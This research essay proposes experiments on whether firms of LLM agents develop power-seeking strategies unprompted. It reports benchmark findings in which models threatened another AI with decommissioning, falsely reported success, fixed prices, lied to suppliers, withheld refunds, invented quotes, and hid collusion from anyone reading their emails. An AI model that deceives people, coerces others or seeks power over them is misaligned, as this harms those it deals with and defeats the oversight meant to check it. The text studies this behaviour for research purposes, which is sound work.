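A neutral prompt may also make agents less persistent. If the purchasing agent stops negotiating after the first offer, the supplier is spared because the agent is doing its job badly. This would show up in the firm's ordinary costs and deliveries.

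Results from ethics prompts are harder to interpret. An agent told to treat suppliers fairly may reject a strategy it found by itself, so if the strategy disappears, that doesn't show that the neutral prompt supplied it. Ethics prompts are still useful for testing whether an instruction can stop the behaviour.

Naming a concern can also draw attention to it. Fish and colleagues changed the undercutting prompt to say that profit now is better than profit later, which in theory should weaken the fear of retaliation. But prices barely moved (1.685 against 1.689), and the agents' plans were 1.8 times as likely to express worry about price wars. The researchers speculate that mentioning the future made the agents think about it more. Similarly, a prompt that forbids making suppliers dependent might introduce the idea, so "treat suppliers fairly" is safer wording.

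Finally, the effect of a prompt depends on the other agents' prompts. When one firm's agent had the profit prompt and its competitor's had the undercutting prompt, the undercutting agent charged less and earned more. The agent with the profit prompt also charged less than it did against an agent with the same prompt. The researcher should therefore change only the purchasing agent's instruction in some runs and all three workers' instructions in others.

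### What a job title brings with it

A role description can supply a strategy even if it contains no instructions. *Dark Triad and Seven Deadly Sins*, a 2026 study of simulated workplaces, argues that language models under social pressure reproduce the coercion that their training data presents as normal in organisations. The Dark Triad is a set of three personality traits, which *Faking Good and Faking Bad in LLMs* (2026) describes as Machiavellianism (strategic manipulation and lying for long-term gain), narcissism (grandiosity and entitlement) and psychopathy (impulsiveness and a lack of empathy).

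In the first of the workplace study's three parts, models formed coalitions, took credit for others' work and issued ultimatums, although nobody had told them to coerce anyone. In the second, the same model refused to coerce when its prompt stressed ethics but produced complete plans for coercion when its prompt stressed deference. The third part covered hoarding resources and free-riding, which the Dark Triad doesn't include.

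The contrast between the two prompts is the most useful finding for a designer, because it suggests that the model had the relevant knowledge in both cases and the prompt determined whether the model used it. The training-data explanation is weaker, because a resemblance between a model's behaviour and a human trait doesn't show that training caused the behaviour. Showing that would require varying the training. The study's abstract omits the models' names, rates and sample sizes, so the result is a reason to include a control but doesn't indicate how large the effect will be.

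Manager Coercion Bench has firmer numbers. Brazilek, Chaudhary and colleagues at Compassion in Machine Learning (CaML) built it in 2026 to measure coercion that nobody asked for. The tested model works in an ordinary office and needs a colleague called Atlas, another language model, to do one small task, such as tidying a data file. Only Atlas can do the task, and it will be decommissioned if it doesn't. Atlas always politely declines. The tested model can then write to Atlas again, report the task as finished or report that it failed. A nine-step scale measures the pressure in its messages, from rephrasing the request to threatening Atlas's existence.

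Six models each did ten tasks three times in every version of the test. In the default version, where the tested model was Atlas's equal, GPT-5.2, Grok 4.3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro threatened Atlas's existence in 89 of 120 conversations. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 did so in 1 of 60.

In conversations where the tested model couldn't see the nine-step scale, the four models from other developers made such threats in 109 of 240 cases (45%) as equals and in 166 of 240 (69%) as managers. Threats were more common from managers in all ten tasks and for every model except Gemini, which was already making threats in most conversations.

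The instructions didn't ask for threats, but the scenario introduces the decommissioning, which gives a model trying to get the file tidied a threat ready to use. A truthful warning about the decommissioning may also look much like a threat. In the default version, the model had to label each message with its level of pressure, which showed it a scale of options. Threats were more common there (74%) than among equals who weren't shown the scale (45%). This is only a hint that the scale encouraged threats, because the two sets of conversations may differ in other ways.

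The difference between developers is also confounded. Atlas ran on Claude Haiku 4.5 in nearly every conversation, so the Claude models were almost always dealing with a model from their own developer. CaML tested whether sharing a developer with Atlas affected Grok and Gemini, but not Claude. The Claude models may simply be gentler, but establishing that would require also testing them with an Atlas from another developer.

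To control for role descriptions, a researcher can remove the business vocabulary. The purchasing agent becomes "unit B", which obtains "part 7" from "source 1" or "source 2" and must spend few tokens on each part. If trapped suppliers become rare, the words "purchasing" and "supplier" may have been leading the model to draw on what it knows about hard bargaining. A milder version keeps the job titles and deletes only words such as "tough" and "competitive". Keluskar, Bhattacharjee and Liu (2026), in *When Does Personality Composition Matter for Multi-Agent LLM Teams?*, note that agents with disagreeable personality prompts write with more hostility, but that whether this changes results is a separate question. The researcher should therefore compare orders and contracts as well as the tone of the emails.

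Business language also carries ethical associations. In a single-seller test by Fish and colleagues, Claude 2.1 refused to continue in two of three runs, citing concern that pricing advice might exploit consumers. An agent that trades tokens for part 7 has no consumers to consider, so removing business language could make a simulated company more ruthless because its agents no longer recognise that anyone might be harmed. Removing it also makes the work harder and may make the simulation look like a puzzle.

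### Decoys and missing channels

One of Zeng and Rudzicz's tools supplied a strategy outright. In the card game they used, secret hints told partners not to challenge each other's bluffs and to challenge the other players instead. Agents that did so were following advice. The private channel contained no advice, but its description presented it as an unfair advantage over others, which strongly suggested how to use it.

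High acceptance may also reflect a habit of accepting whatever is offered. To check this, Zeng and Rudzicz offered fair tools that every player could have. The ten models that had accepted the unfair tools also accepted these 95% to 100% of the time. Qwen2.5-72B accepted the fair tools and refused the unfair ones, so it evidently distinguished between them, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused all four. When the researchers described the secret tools in neutral words, both models began to accept them. Claude accepted the channel every time and the hints 49% of the time. Researchers therefore need to paraphrase tool descriptions as well as prompts.

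For the mixer firm, a decoy does the same job as the fair tool. If the contract form has an optional box for exclusive supply, the researcher adds equally prominent boxes that have nothing to do with power, such as one for packaging colour. An agent that ticks every box isn't seeking exclusivity. If it ticks the exclusivity box in 60% of contracts and the decoys in 10%, it is responding to what the box says. Decoys lengthen the form and can distract a weaker model. They may also affect power in ways the designer didn't foresee, since an agent could demand special packaging that makes the motors hard to sell to anyone else.

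Removing the suggestive box or channel is a stronger control. If agents then write an exclusivity clause in their own words, the box wasn't necessary. Something similar happened with prices in a study by Anthropic. According to the press report *When AI Agents Clash*, agents colluded over a private channel, and after the researchers removed it, the agents matched each other's prices "to the penny" using the public listings. *Institutional AI* (2026) also cites experiments in which firms run by language models divided up a market without communicating directly, although they had lasting memories.

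These cases show that coordination can survive without a private channel, but they don't show that the agents invented it, because matching a visible price is a familiar tactic. If coordination stops when a channel closes, the agents may have got the strategy from the channel, or they may already have had it and needed the channel to carry it out. Opening the channel late in the run can help distinguish these explanations. If the agents' notes mention the strategy before the channel opens, they didn't get it from the channel.

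Removing an option can cause bad behaviour as well as prevent it. In Manager Coercion Bench, Grok and Gemini each falsely reported success in at least 20 of 30 conversations when they had no way to report failure. When they could report failure, Grok never falsely reported success and Gemini did so once. A purchasing agent that can't tell anyone its target is impossible might pressure a supplier for the same reason, so every version of the simulated firm should let its workers report failure.

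### An economy that no model has read about

Controls on prompts and tools don't remove what a model learned in training, and some of what language models do in markets clearly comes from there. GPT-4 reached high prices within 300 periods, while the Q-learning programs needed hundreds of thousands. Fish and colleagues also print the notes of an agent that planned a "loss leader strategy" before it had any sales data, so it can't have learned the term from feedback. (It chose a price of $1.50 for a product that cost $1, so it wasn't selling at a loss.)

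Nobody can yet trace such behaviour to particular training documents, which Fish and colleagues describe as an open problem in computer science. It would also be hard to train a capable model on text without any business in it, since debt, monopoly and dependence appear even in novels and history books.

Repeating a test with different models only partly controls for the effects of training. *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026) measured how often models cooperated in a group game with no manager and no communication. Claude cooperated 100% of the time, DeepSeek 64%, Grok 16% and Qwen never. Models evidently differ widely in their tendencies, so a strategy that appears with only one model may reflect that model's tendencies. A strategy that appears with all of them could still come from training, because models from different developers are trained on much of the same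 text.

A stronger control is to put the firm in an invented economy where familiar tactics don't reliably work. For example, suppose that in half the runs, a supplier that accepts three offers in a row from one buyer can't refuse the fourth. In the other half, it can't refuse the fourth after refusing three in a row. The program that enforces the contracts applies the rule, and the agents see only what happens to their offers.

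A buyer gains control under the first rule by making three generous offers and then asking for a very low price, and under the second by making three offers that nobody would accept. Agents that only copy familiar tactics should make similar opening offers in both economies and keep making them. If firms in the two economies develop different habits that fit their own economy's rule, the difference must come from what happened during the run, because the prompts, tools and models are the same.

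This proposed design has drawbacks. With thirty offers to a supplier, an agent can go through the four-offer sequence only seven times, which may not be enough to learn it. If the agents learn nothing, the researcher can't conclude that they were copying in the ordinary market, since the rule may have been too obscure. Results from such an odd economy are also weaker evidence about real firms.

Strange rules may also make an agent more likely to believe that it is in a test or a simulation, which is called simulation awareness. Even in an ordinary office setting, CaML found signs of this belief in DeepSeek's written reasoning in 10 of 30 conversations as a manager and 4 of 30 as an equal. DeepSeek tended to make its most serious threats in those conversations. An agent that thinks it is solving a puzzle may look for a hidden trick, which would make the company seem more inventive than it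 is.

### Is recombination novelty?

A sceptic can argue that even the invented economy doesn't rule out training data as the source of a strategy. Generous offers followed by a demand look a lot like an introductory discount, and refusing to improve a bad offer is ordinary haggling. On this argument, anything a company of language models does can be broken down into pieces that were in the training data, and rearranging those pieces is retrieval rather than discovery. Axios' *When AI agents help each other instead of following orders* (2026) reports a related doubt that what looks like coordination among agents that seemed loyal to one another may be statistical mimicry of human social behaviour.

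The usual reply is that human strategy is also recombination, and that if known ingredients ruled out novelty, hardly any firm would ever have had a new strategy. Toyota engineer Taiichi Ohno got the idea of restocking parts only as workers used them from the way American supermarkets filled their shelves. The resulting production system was new, even though supermarket shelves and factories already existed. Nelson and Winter likewise described innovation as largely a recombination of existing things.

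The reply seems right, and it refutes the claim that recombination can never be new, but it doesn't show that a particular company of agents has found anything. Ohno had not read a book that already contained his combination. The motor maker's predicament is in many books, so a model could have reproduced the whole pattern from its training data. A test therefore needs to establish whether the combination was already in the model or came together during the run.

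*Generative AI collective behavior needs an interactionist paradigm* (2026) argues that researchers should study how a model's prior knowledge interacts with its social setting to produce group behaviour. If the two interact, it may be impossible to say what share of a strategy comes from training, just as it is impossible to say what share of a rectangle's area comes from its width.

An experiment can still support a weaker claim about what produced the strategy. The researcher compares the company's strategy with the novelty baseline, which comes from agents working alone with the same model, knowledge and tools. An agent's failure to name a tactic is only weak evidence that it doesn't know the tactic. The pricing agents with the profit prompt knew that lower prices increase sales volume, although this wasn't in the prompt, and the researchers discovered that the agents knew it only by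 asking them. The baseline therefore needs direct questions as well as open ones.

Implantation can then test whether the strategy depends on something the company learned. In the mixer firm, the researcher would restart several copies of a run just before the purchasing agent approaches the bowl maker. Some copies would keep the note that small suppliers give way to large customers, while the rest would have it replaced with an equally long note about delivery times. If the agent traps the bowl maker in 50% of the first group and 10% of the second, the stored lesson matters. If the rates are equal, the agent probably didn't need the lesson, and copying from training data becomes the better explanation.

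Suppose the strategy persists under neutral and paraphrased prompts, with plain role descriptions and without suggestive tools. Suppose also that it depends on lessons from the run, and that single agents with the same knowledge rarely produce it. The researcher could then say that the company combined known moves into a pattern nobody had requested. This would count against the view that the company was only carrying out a plan supplied by its designers or training. It would not show that the strategy was new to the world, and the model might still have been able to describe it if asked in the right way.

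## What simulated businesses in competition have shown

In June 2026, an AI agent running a simulated vending machine came up with a plan much like the one that trapped the motor maker. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) quotes the agent's plan to make a rival its wholesale customer, which would bring in money "while locking him into a dependent relationship where I control the supply chain". The agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 model. Andon Labs is a San Francisco startup that tests agents by having them run businesses.

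The plan is a power-relevant strategy, but not an unplanned one, because a single agent held the firm's whole goal and wrote down why dependence would serve it. The same is true of nearly everything competing agents have done in these tests, so the results are better evidence of what planners do than of whether a firm needs one to behave strategically.

### How the vending test works

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tests whether an agent can keep a simple business going for a long time. The agent orders stock, sets prices and pays daily fees. Each job is easy, but a run takes more than 20 million tokens, and results varied a lot.

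The current version, Vending-Bench 2, adds suppliers that try to cheat the agent, deliveries that arrive late or never, and customers who want refunds. The agent starts with $500 and has one simulated year. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the score is the final account balance, averaged over five runs. The Japanese news site TechFeed reports that a run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages and 60 to 100 million tokens. A conference slide from Andon Labs, which AI Engineer (2026) reproduces, gives 2,000 turns, presumably because one turn can include several messages. Either figure allows far more than the thirty cycles of decision and result that the mixer firm needs.

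In the multi-player version, Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run vending machines at the same location. They can email each other, trade goods and send money. Each agent knows that the others are AIs, but human names hide which model runs which machine. Customers almost always buy the cheapest option, so price wars are common.

The benchmark's system prompt instructs the agent to "do whatever it takes" to maximise its bank balance after a year. This instruction doesn't specify a tactic, but the mixer firm would use similar wording for its pressure version, so the benchmark has no neutral version for comparison.

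*Andon Labs*, a page of notes on the system card for Claude Mythos Preview (the safety report that Anthropic publishes with a model), quotes an Arena prompt that went further by threatening to shut down agents that made too little profit. Other Arena rounds may have used different wording. The threat makes survival depend on rank. An agent that only wants a large balance gains from a rival's losses only if they bring it customers, but an agent that has to beat its rivals gains from any loss they suffer. The prompt therefore gives agents a reason to seek power over each other, though it doesn't tell them how.

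### Results by model

Claude Opus 5 topped the single-player table, with an average of $11,181.87, and came second in the Arena round of July 2026, where it competed against rivals. The two results are easy to confuse. TechFeed summarises an article whose headline says Opus 5 colluded with rivals "to win a year-long business simulation", but Opus 5 had no rivals in the single-player simulation.

| Model | Alone | In the Arena | Reported conduct |
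|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | About $8,017 | Organised a cartel with all three rivals | False claims to suppliers, unpaid refunds, deception of rivals |
| Opus 4.7 | Best of the models tested by early June | Lost to GPT-5.5, beat Opus 4.8 | Deception and power-seeking |
| GPT-5.5 | | Beat Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 | No deception; accepted no price-fixing in five runs |
| Opus 4.8 | Well below Opus 4.7 | Lost to GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, beat Fable 5 | Price-fixing, but less often than earlier Claude models |
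| Fable 5 | Well below Opus 4.7 | Lost to GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 | Price-fixing, a lie to a supplier, the plan for a dependent rival |
| Opus 5 | About $11,182 | About $7,000, second of three | Invented quotes, 11 broken agreements |

Even the best single-player average is less than a fifth of the $63,000 that Andon Labs thinks a strong human strategy could earn. So if a firm of agents fails to find a route to power in this market, that is only weak evidence that the route doesn't exist.

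Opus 4.6 earned 46% more than Gemini 3 Pro in the single-player test, based on balances reported by the business magazine Inc. According to the website Claude World, it told one supplier that it bought more than 500 units a month "exclusively from you", although it had ordered from others and placed only one more order with that supplier. The supplier cut its price by 40%. In its review of the year, the agent listed "Refund Avoidance" among its successes because it had saved hundreds of dollars.

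The Arena cartel began with ordinary emails. Claudius Papirus reads one out in *Claude Opus 4.6 is Smarter — and Harder to Monitor*, a video about the system card. The agent told a competitor that it and another seller were coordinating prices "to avoid a race to the bottom", and asked the competitor to join them. According to the video, Anthropic advises extra care when a prompt tells Claude Opus 4.6 to pursue a narrow objective single-mindedly.

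The news digest Distill Intelligence reports that, in Andon Labs' comparison, GPT-5.5 did better in the Arena than Opus 4.7 without deceiving anyone, while Opus 4.7 lied and sought power. This shows that an agent can win there without cheating. It is much weaker evidence that cheating doesn't raise profits, because the two models may also differ in how well they buy, price and restock. A researcher could test this by blocking one model's messages about prices in half the runs and comparing its profits with those in the other half.

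Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) lists forming price cartels, lying about refunds and using supplies to dictate a competitor's prices as behaviour of recent Claude models. Of these, it reports only price-fixing in Opus 4.8. One agent considered whether others could report "collusion", noted that the simulation had a tool for reporting unfair behaviour, and decided that price coordination was allowed. It raised its main drink prices by about 34%. An agent also threatened a competitor with a price war that it said the competitor would lose, which is a much more explicit deterrent than anything in the Q-learning experiments.

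Better training may not explain why Opus 4.8 didn't use these tactics, because it was also bad at the job. It sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did, paid roughly double for its goods and often left its machine mostly empty. An agent with an empty machine has no stock to withhold from a rival. But Fable 5 also performed poorly and still planned to make a competitor dependent, so poor performance alone doesn't prevent such plans.

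Part of the poor performance may come from memory. When an agent's history outgrows the text it can read at once, it has to compress that history and loses detail. Opus 4.8 did much better at its "High" reasoning setting than at "Max", where it used about five times as many reasoning tokens and compressed its history more than twice as often. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 also gives high rather than maximum effort as that model's best setting on Vending-Bench. A researcher testing selection by feedback should therefore fix the setting and log every compression, because a company might fail to build up a strategy simply because its agents forgot what had worked.

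Andon Labs ran five Arena rounds with Fable 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Only Fable 5 proposed fixing prices. Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals, and GPT-5.5 never did. In other internal simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12.

Fable 5 also wrote to other agents about six times as often as Opus 4.8, and more than twice as large a share of its emails concerned coordination, so it sent at least twelve times as many emails about coordination. An agent that sends more emails has more chances to start a cartel, which may explain some of the gap in the number of cartels, but it doesn't explain why a larger share of Fable 5's emails concerned coordination.

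In one run, the agent called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later considered an agreement that could pass as "market stabilization". It often used the simulated setting as an excuse. The news aggregator NeuronFeed reports another case in which the agent turned down a cartel in writing while privately planning to match the other sellers' prices, so anyone searching only its emails would have classed it as honest.

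In the July round, GPT-5.6 Sol earned about $7,400, Opus 5 about $7,000, and Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, about $3,200. All three paid $1.50 a bottle for drinks. According to Reece (2026), quoting TechCrunch, Sol proposed that nobody sell drinks for less than $2.15, then cut its own price to $2.14 when the others agreed.

Such an agreement is hard to sustain in the Arena because a seller can gain so much by undercutting the others. At $2.15, a seller earns 65 cents a bottle. At $2.14, it earns 64 cents but attracts nearly all the customers, as long as the others keep to the agreement. If the three sellers had been sharing the market equally and Sol had enough stock, its profit would have almost tripled. In the baseline market of Calvano and colleagues, where customers don't all switch to the cheaper product, the most profitable cut from the monopoly price would raise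 a firm's profit for that period by only about 22%.

According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*, Opus 5 broke 11 truces across all runs, Sol two and Kimi one. These counts don't show which model was least trustworthy, because that depends on how many agreements each one made. Opus 5 also invented competitors' quotes when negotiating with suppliers, and paid customers only $8.54 in refunds over six Arena runs. At one point it recognised that fixing prices could violate the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, but it later proposed setting price floors and dividing products between sellers.

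### Price-fixing in an auction

Another experiment used a milder prompt, without the phrase "whatever it takes". *An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models* describes an eight-round auction with three buyers and three sellers, all language models. Each agent had to maximise its total profit over the session. The agents could see past trades but not each other's current bids, and they had a chat channel that the prompt compared to WhatsApp. The prompt explained how to send messages and allowed agents to stay silent, but it did not suggest a use for the messages.

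Models from every major developer used the channel to fix prices. Sellers agreed on minimum prices, took turns winning and told each other when to sit out a round. Another language model, OpenAI's o3, read the logs and rated the illegality of their conduct from 0 to 10. The table shows the share of games in which each model's conduct was rated at least 7.

| Share of games | Models |
|---|---|
| 60% or more | Grok 4 (75%), DeepSeek R1 (71%), o4-mini (62%) |
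| 40% to 59% | Qwen-3 235B (57%), o3 (51%), Mistral Medium 3 (47%) |
| 30% to 39% | Gemini 2.5 Pro (39%), Claude Opus 4 (36%), Claude Sonnet 4 (32%), Grok 3 Mini (30%) |
| Below 30% | DeepSeek V3 (26%), GPT-4o (23%), Grok 3 (19%) |

These percentages are less reliable than they look. The grader was also one of the contestants, and the study reports no human check of its scores. It also doesn't give the number of games per model, so readers can't tell whether the gap between 36% and 47% is due to chance. Some game numbers appear under two different models, which suggests that models played in mixed groups. If so, an agent that met Grok 4 more often would have received more invitations to collude.

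The grader also seems to have scored what agents said more than what they achieved. One Qwen agent got 9 out of 10 for repeated public appeals to fix prices, whether or not anyone followed them. A better measure would compare prices in the same auction with and without the chat.

In some games, the experimenters stopped agents from messaging others in the same role, so sellers could no longer form a cartel by chat. Some sellers made deals with buyers instead. The auction set the price of each trade halfway between the bid and the asking price, so a DeepSeek seller told a buyer to bid 59 while the seller asked for 11, which gave a price of 35. The high bid and low asking price presumably also put both agents ahead of their competitors in the matching. The trick is clever and probably harder to copy from a textbook than a price floor, but it depends on a pricing rule that the study calls unrealistic,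 and the reported examples don't show how often agents found it.

The prompt also told every agent that it was "solely" an execution algorithm and that a separate system handled the wider strategy. This instruction didn't remove the planner, because each agent still had total profit as its goal and could plan by choosing every bid for its effect on that goal.

### Uninstructed and unplanned

A strategy is uninstructed if nobody asked for it, though the agent may still have planned it. Vending-Bench and the auction provide good evidence of uninstructed strategies, because their prompts don't mention cartels, false quotes or captive customers, yet agents produced each of these or planned to. The evidence from the auction is better because the Vending-Bench prompt includes the phrase "whatever it takes", which comes close to giving permission.

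Neither experiment provides much evidence of unplanned strategies. A vending agent controls the whole firm, and its prompt contains the firm's whole objective. In its notes, the agent often judges a tactic by its effect on profits, as Opus 4.6 did when it reviewed its refunds. Such an agent is a whole-goal planner by the definition used for the mixer firm, and a proponent of the planner view would expect this behaviour.

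The written plans may not have caused the behaviour. A model may settle on a tactic out of habit and then produce a reason for it, and Fable 5's changing account of price-fixing makes that quite believable. This weakens the case that the agents planned, but it doesn't support the selection view, because an agent that copies a cartel from its training data and then justifies it hasn't discovered anything through feedback. A researcher could test whether the plan mattered through implantation, by replacing the note about dependence with one about restocking and checking whether the agent still makes the offer.

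The selection view is more convincing when applied to the group. Each agent in a cartel pursues profit for its own firm, and none is assigned to maximise the sellers' combined profit, so the cartel could count as an unplanned strategy of the group. That arguably describes the two Q-learning programs, which couldn't communicate. The auction agents, however, openly discussed their joint results, and one Claude agent congratulated the other sellers because "we've pushed clearing prices from 66 to 83". An agent that proposes a price for all the sellers because they will all earn more is planning for the group, even if nobody assigned it that task.

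The case in which Fable 5 refused the cartel but planned to match prices is more interesting here. If several agents did the same, prices could stay high without an agreement or a group plan. But each agent would still be planning for its own firm, so this too would leave open whether a firm can develop a strategy without a planner.

### Dividing the vending business

The Arena would make a good starting point for a planner-free test, because agents there have already shown that a firm can try to gain power over a rival through its supplies. No published study seems to have split one of its firms among agents with local targets. One way to do it would be to give the work to four agents:

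| Agent | Local target | What it sees |
|---|---|---|
| Buying | Lowest cost per item | Supplier offers, invoices and deliveries |
| Stock | No empty slots and little left in storage | Stock counts and how fast items sell |
| Pricing | Highest income from each slot | Its own sales and the prices on nearby machines |
| Trade | Sell surplus goods above cost | The surplus list and emails from other operators |

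A rival could then become dependent through a series of steps that each improve some agent's own result. The buying agent orders in bulk to get a discount, which fills the storeroom. The stock agent lists the surplus, and the trade agent offers it to a rival for less than the rival's own supplier charges. The rival stops ordering elsewhere. When the next delivery is late, the stock agent keeps everything for its own machine, so the rival runs out of drinks and its customers switch to that machine. The stock agent sees its items sell faster and may note that holding back surplus helps.

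The route to the strategy mustn't be too easy for one agent to see. A stock agent that also reads the emails could work out that an empty rival machine means faster sales, and deliberately leave the rival without stock. It would be planning for its own target, not the firm's, but the strategy would hardly have come from the company as a whole. The researcher can check for this by testing each agent in turn with the other three replaced by simple programs. If the stock agent produces the whole pattern by itself, its target or its information is too broad.

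The local targets given to agents can also determine a test's result. A pricing agent told to sell as many items as possible will undercut everyone and never join a cartel, while one told to earn the highest margin per item has a reason to join. A result that appears with only one reasonable set of targets reflects the targets more than the company, so at least two sets are necessary.

The experiment needs four versions of the firm, all with the same tools and total token budget:

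1. One agent runs the firm and has the whole goal, as in the existing Arena.
2. Four agents run it, and all have the whole goal.
3. Four agents run it, and each has only its local target.
4. Four agents run it with local targets, and the trade agent also has the whole goal.

Comparing the first two versions shows the effect of dividing the work, and comparing the second and third shows the effect of the goal. The fourth checks that the experiment can detect a planner. If rivals become dependent in the first version and almost never in the third, that supports the planner view, provided that the divided firm still keeps its machine full. If they become dependent about as often in the third as in the second, and the workers can't name the objective any better than fresh copies can, the selection view has passed a serious test. Copying could still explain that result, so the novelty baseline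 is still necessary.

Several parts of the Arena would reveal the goal to the agents. The researcher has to remove the "whatever it takes" line and any threat of shutdown, and block the workers' access to the bank balance, because an agent that can see the balance can start trying to raise it. Emails from competitors are harder to control. A rival that proposes a cartel "so that we all make more profit" gives the trade agent both a goal and a tactic. GPT-5.5 neither proposed nor accepted price-fixing in the five reported rounds, so it would be a safer rival than Fable 5. A pilot should check that it is willing to buy surplus stock at all.

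Token use is a practical problem. If each Arena firm uses as many tokens as a single-player firm, a run with three firms needs 180 to 300 million. The researcher could reduce this by running one rival instead of two, or by shortening the year, but the rival needs enough time to give up its own suppliers before the firm's first shortage.

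## Measuring power, novelty and where a strategy came from

If rivals of the divided vending firm begin to run out of drinks, a researcher still has to establish whether the firm gained power, whether the tactic was new and which agent, if any, thought of it. Each needs its own measurement, since a firm can gain power with a textbook tactic or gain none with a new one.

### An exact definition of power

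Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. To measure it in some situation, they take many possible goals, ask how well the best possible plan would do on each one from there, and average the answers:

$$\text{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\right]$$

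Here $s$ is the situation, $R$ is a goal, written as a reward for each situation, and $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution the goals are drawn from. $V^*_R$ is the most reward a perfect planner could collect from $s$ onwards, and $\gamma$ sets how much later rewards count. Subtracting $R(s)$ removes the reward for already being in $s$, which the agent can't influence. The fraction in front turns the total into a kind of average per period.

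Suppose the reward in each situation is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent in a dead end scores 1/2, the average of one draw. An agent that can either stay where it is or move permanently to one other place scores 2/3, the average of the larger of two draws. Similarly, a motor maker that could settle with any of four customers would score 4/5, and one with a single customer left would score 1/2.

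Nobody can compute this directly for a simulated company. The formula requires a finite list of situations, the probability of moving between them, and the best possible plan for every goal. But the company's situation includes every message and note, and what happens next depends on how other language models reply. The result also depends on the choice of goals. Turner and colleagues point out that if the only goal is to be shut down, being shut down has the maximum power.

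A researcher could roughly estimate the firm's power in a few runs. For each run, the researcher restarts the company from a saved state, puts one capable agent in charge, gives it one of twenty goals and scores the result from 0 to 1. The average score is probably a low estimate of the firm's power in that state, because the agent won't plan perfectly. Comparing it with the average from a state in which the motor maker is still free would show what the firm gained. This procedure is a proposal, and it would be expensive.

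Asking a language model to rate the firm's power takes less computation but is unreliable. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) uses a different measure, empowerment, which is how strongly an agent's actions can determine what it later observes. When the researchers gave Gemini 2.5 Flash the formal definition and statistics about the environment, its ratings were systematically too high.

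### Proxies that a program can count

For most runs, the researcher needs quantities that a program can calculate from the firm's accounts and messages. These four cover most of the working definition of a power-relevant strategy:

| Proxy | How to count it in the mixer firm | When it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Control of supply | The share of a rival's motors that comes from capacity the firm has reserved or could take over | The rival can easily buy elsewhere |
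| Decision rights | The share of the motor maker's decisions on design, output and delivery that follow the firm's proposals | The motor maker would have decided the same anyway |
| Control of information | How much worse the motor maker forecasts demand when the researcher withholds the firm's messages | It could get the same facts from somebody else |
| Cost of replacement or correction | The money and time it takes a partner to replace the firm, or the owners to reverse the arrangement | The firm is slow at everything |

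*Emergent Relational Order in LLM Agent Societies* (2026) offers a useful precedent for measuring decision rights. In its simulations of 18 agents, it compares the work one agent proposes for another with the work the second agent then does, and excludes proposals that agents make to themselves. A match doesn't prove influence, because the second agent may have intended to do that work anyway. Before the mixer firm's proposal arrives, the researcher could ask a copy of the motor maker what it intends to do, and then count only the decisions that change.

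Concentration indices are easy to calculate but incomplete. The Herfindahl–Hirschman index is the sum of the squared shares. For the motor maker's sales, it rises from 0.25 with four equal customers to 0.68 when one customer buys 80% and another 20%. *Power and Control in Complex Networks* (2026) notes that such measures show how much the largest players hold but give little information about everyone else. They also don't account for how easily the motor maker could find a new customer.

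The cost of replacement measures that, and it can be converted into the largest discount the motor maker would give to keep the firm as a customer. Suppose a motor sells for $20 and earns its maker $5.

- At the start, the firm buys 200 standard motors a month. If it left, the motor maker would need two months to replace the sales, and the thirty days' notice covers one of them. It would lose $200 \times 5 = \$1{,}000$. Spread over the 2,400 motors that the firm buys in a year, that is $0.42 per motor, or 2% of the price.
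- Later, the firm buys 800 motors a month with the special shaft. Replacing it would take six months, of which notice covers one, and cost $10,000 in new tooling. The loss is $5 \times 800 \times 5 + 10{,}000 = \$30{,}000$. Over 9,600 motors, that is $3.13 each, or 16%.

A demand for ten per cent off should therefore fail at the start and succeed later. The researcher also has to work out what the firm would lose by changing suppliers. If it would lose as much as the supplier, the two depend on each other and neither has much control.

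A test of behaviour is a useful check on the sum. A script sends the motor maker the same demand for a ten per cent price cut in copies of the run from the start and from the later date. If the motor maker accepts as often at the start as later, the language model playing it just tends to agree to demands, and the low prices are not evidence of power.

### Three degrees of novelty

A strategy can be new in at least three senses, each harder to establish than the one before.

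- **Absent from the prompt.** No instruction, tool description or shared file contains the tactic. A person has to read them to check.
- **Absent from the baseline.** The same model, working alone, neither lists the tactic nor uses it.
- **Absent from known business practice.** People who know the trade, and the relevant books and court cases, can't find a precedent.

The trapped motor maker could meet the first standard but would certainly fail the last. Failing the last doesn't matter much for the dispute about planners, because a company could arrive at an old tactic without anyone planning it. The baseline matters more because it shows whether a single copy of the model would have produced the tactic without the organisation.

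To build the baseline, the researcher first asks fresh copies of the model for ways to cut the cost of motors, using several wordings and at least a hundred samples. Other copies then play the purchasing role alone in the same market, with simple programs in place of the other agents. A third set of copies gets all three local targets and the company's total token budget, as in the single-agent control for the orchestrator.

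A hundred baseline samples are too few to rule out a rare tactic. If the model produces a tactic with probability $p$ each time, the chance that it's missing from $n$ independent samples is $(1-p)^n$. At $p = 0.01$, the tactic has a 37% chance of being missing from a hundred samples. But a company of three agents over thirty cycles makes at least ninety decisions, so the same tactic would turn up in about 60% of runs. The researcher could easily mistake a rare idea for one that only the company could find. The baseline therefore needs many more samples than one run has decisions.

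A model may have learned a tactic that it never lists, so the baseline also needs direct questions. The researcher can describe half of the strategy and ask the model to complete it, then describe all of it and ask what would happen to the motor maker. If the model never lists the captive supplier but predicts the result correctly, it already had the knowledge. The simulated company may still have contributed the circumstances in which the model used that knowledge.

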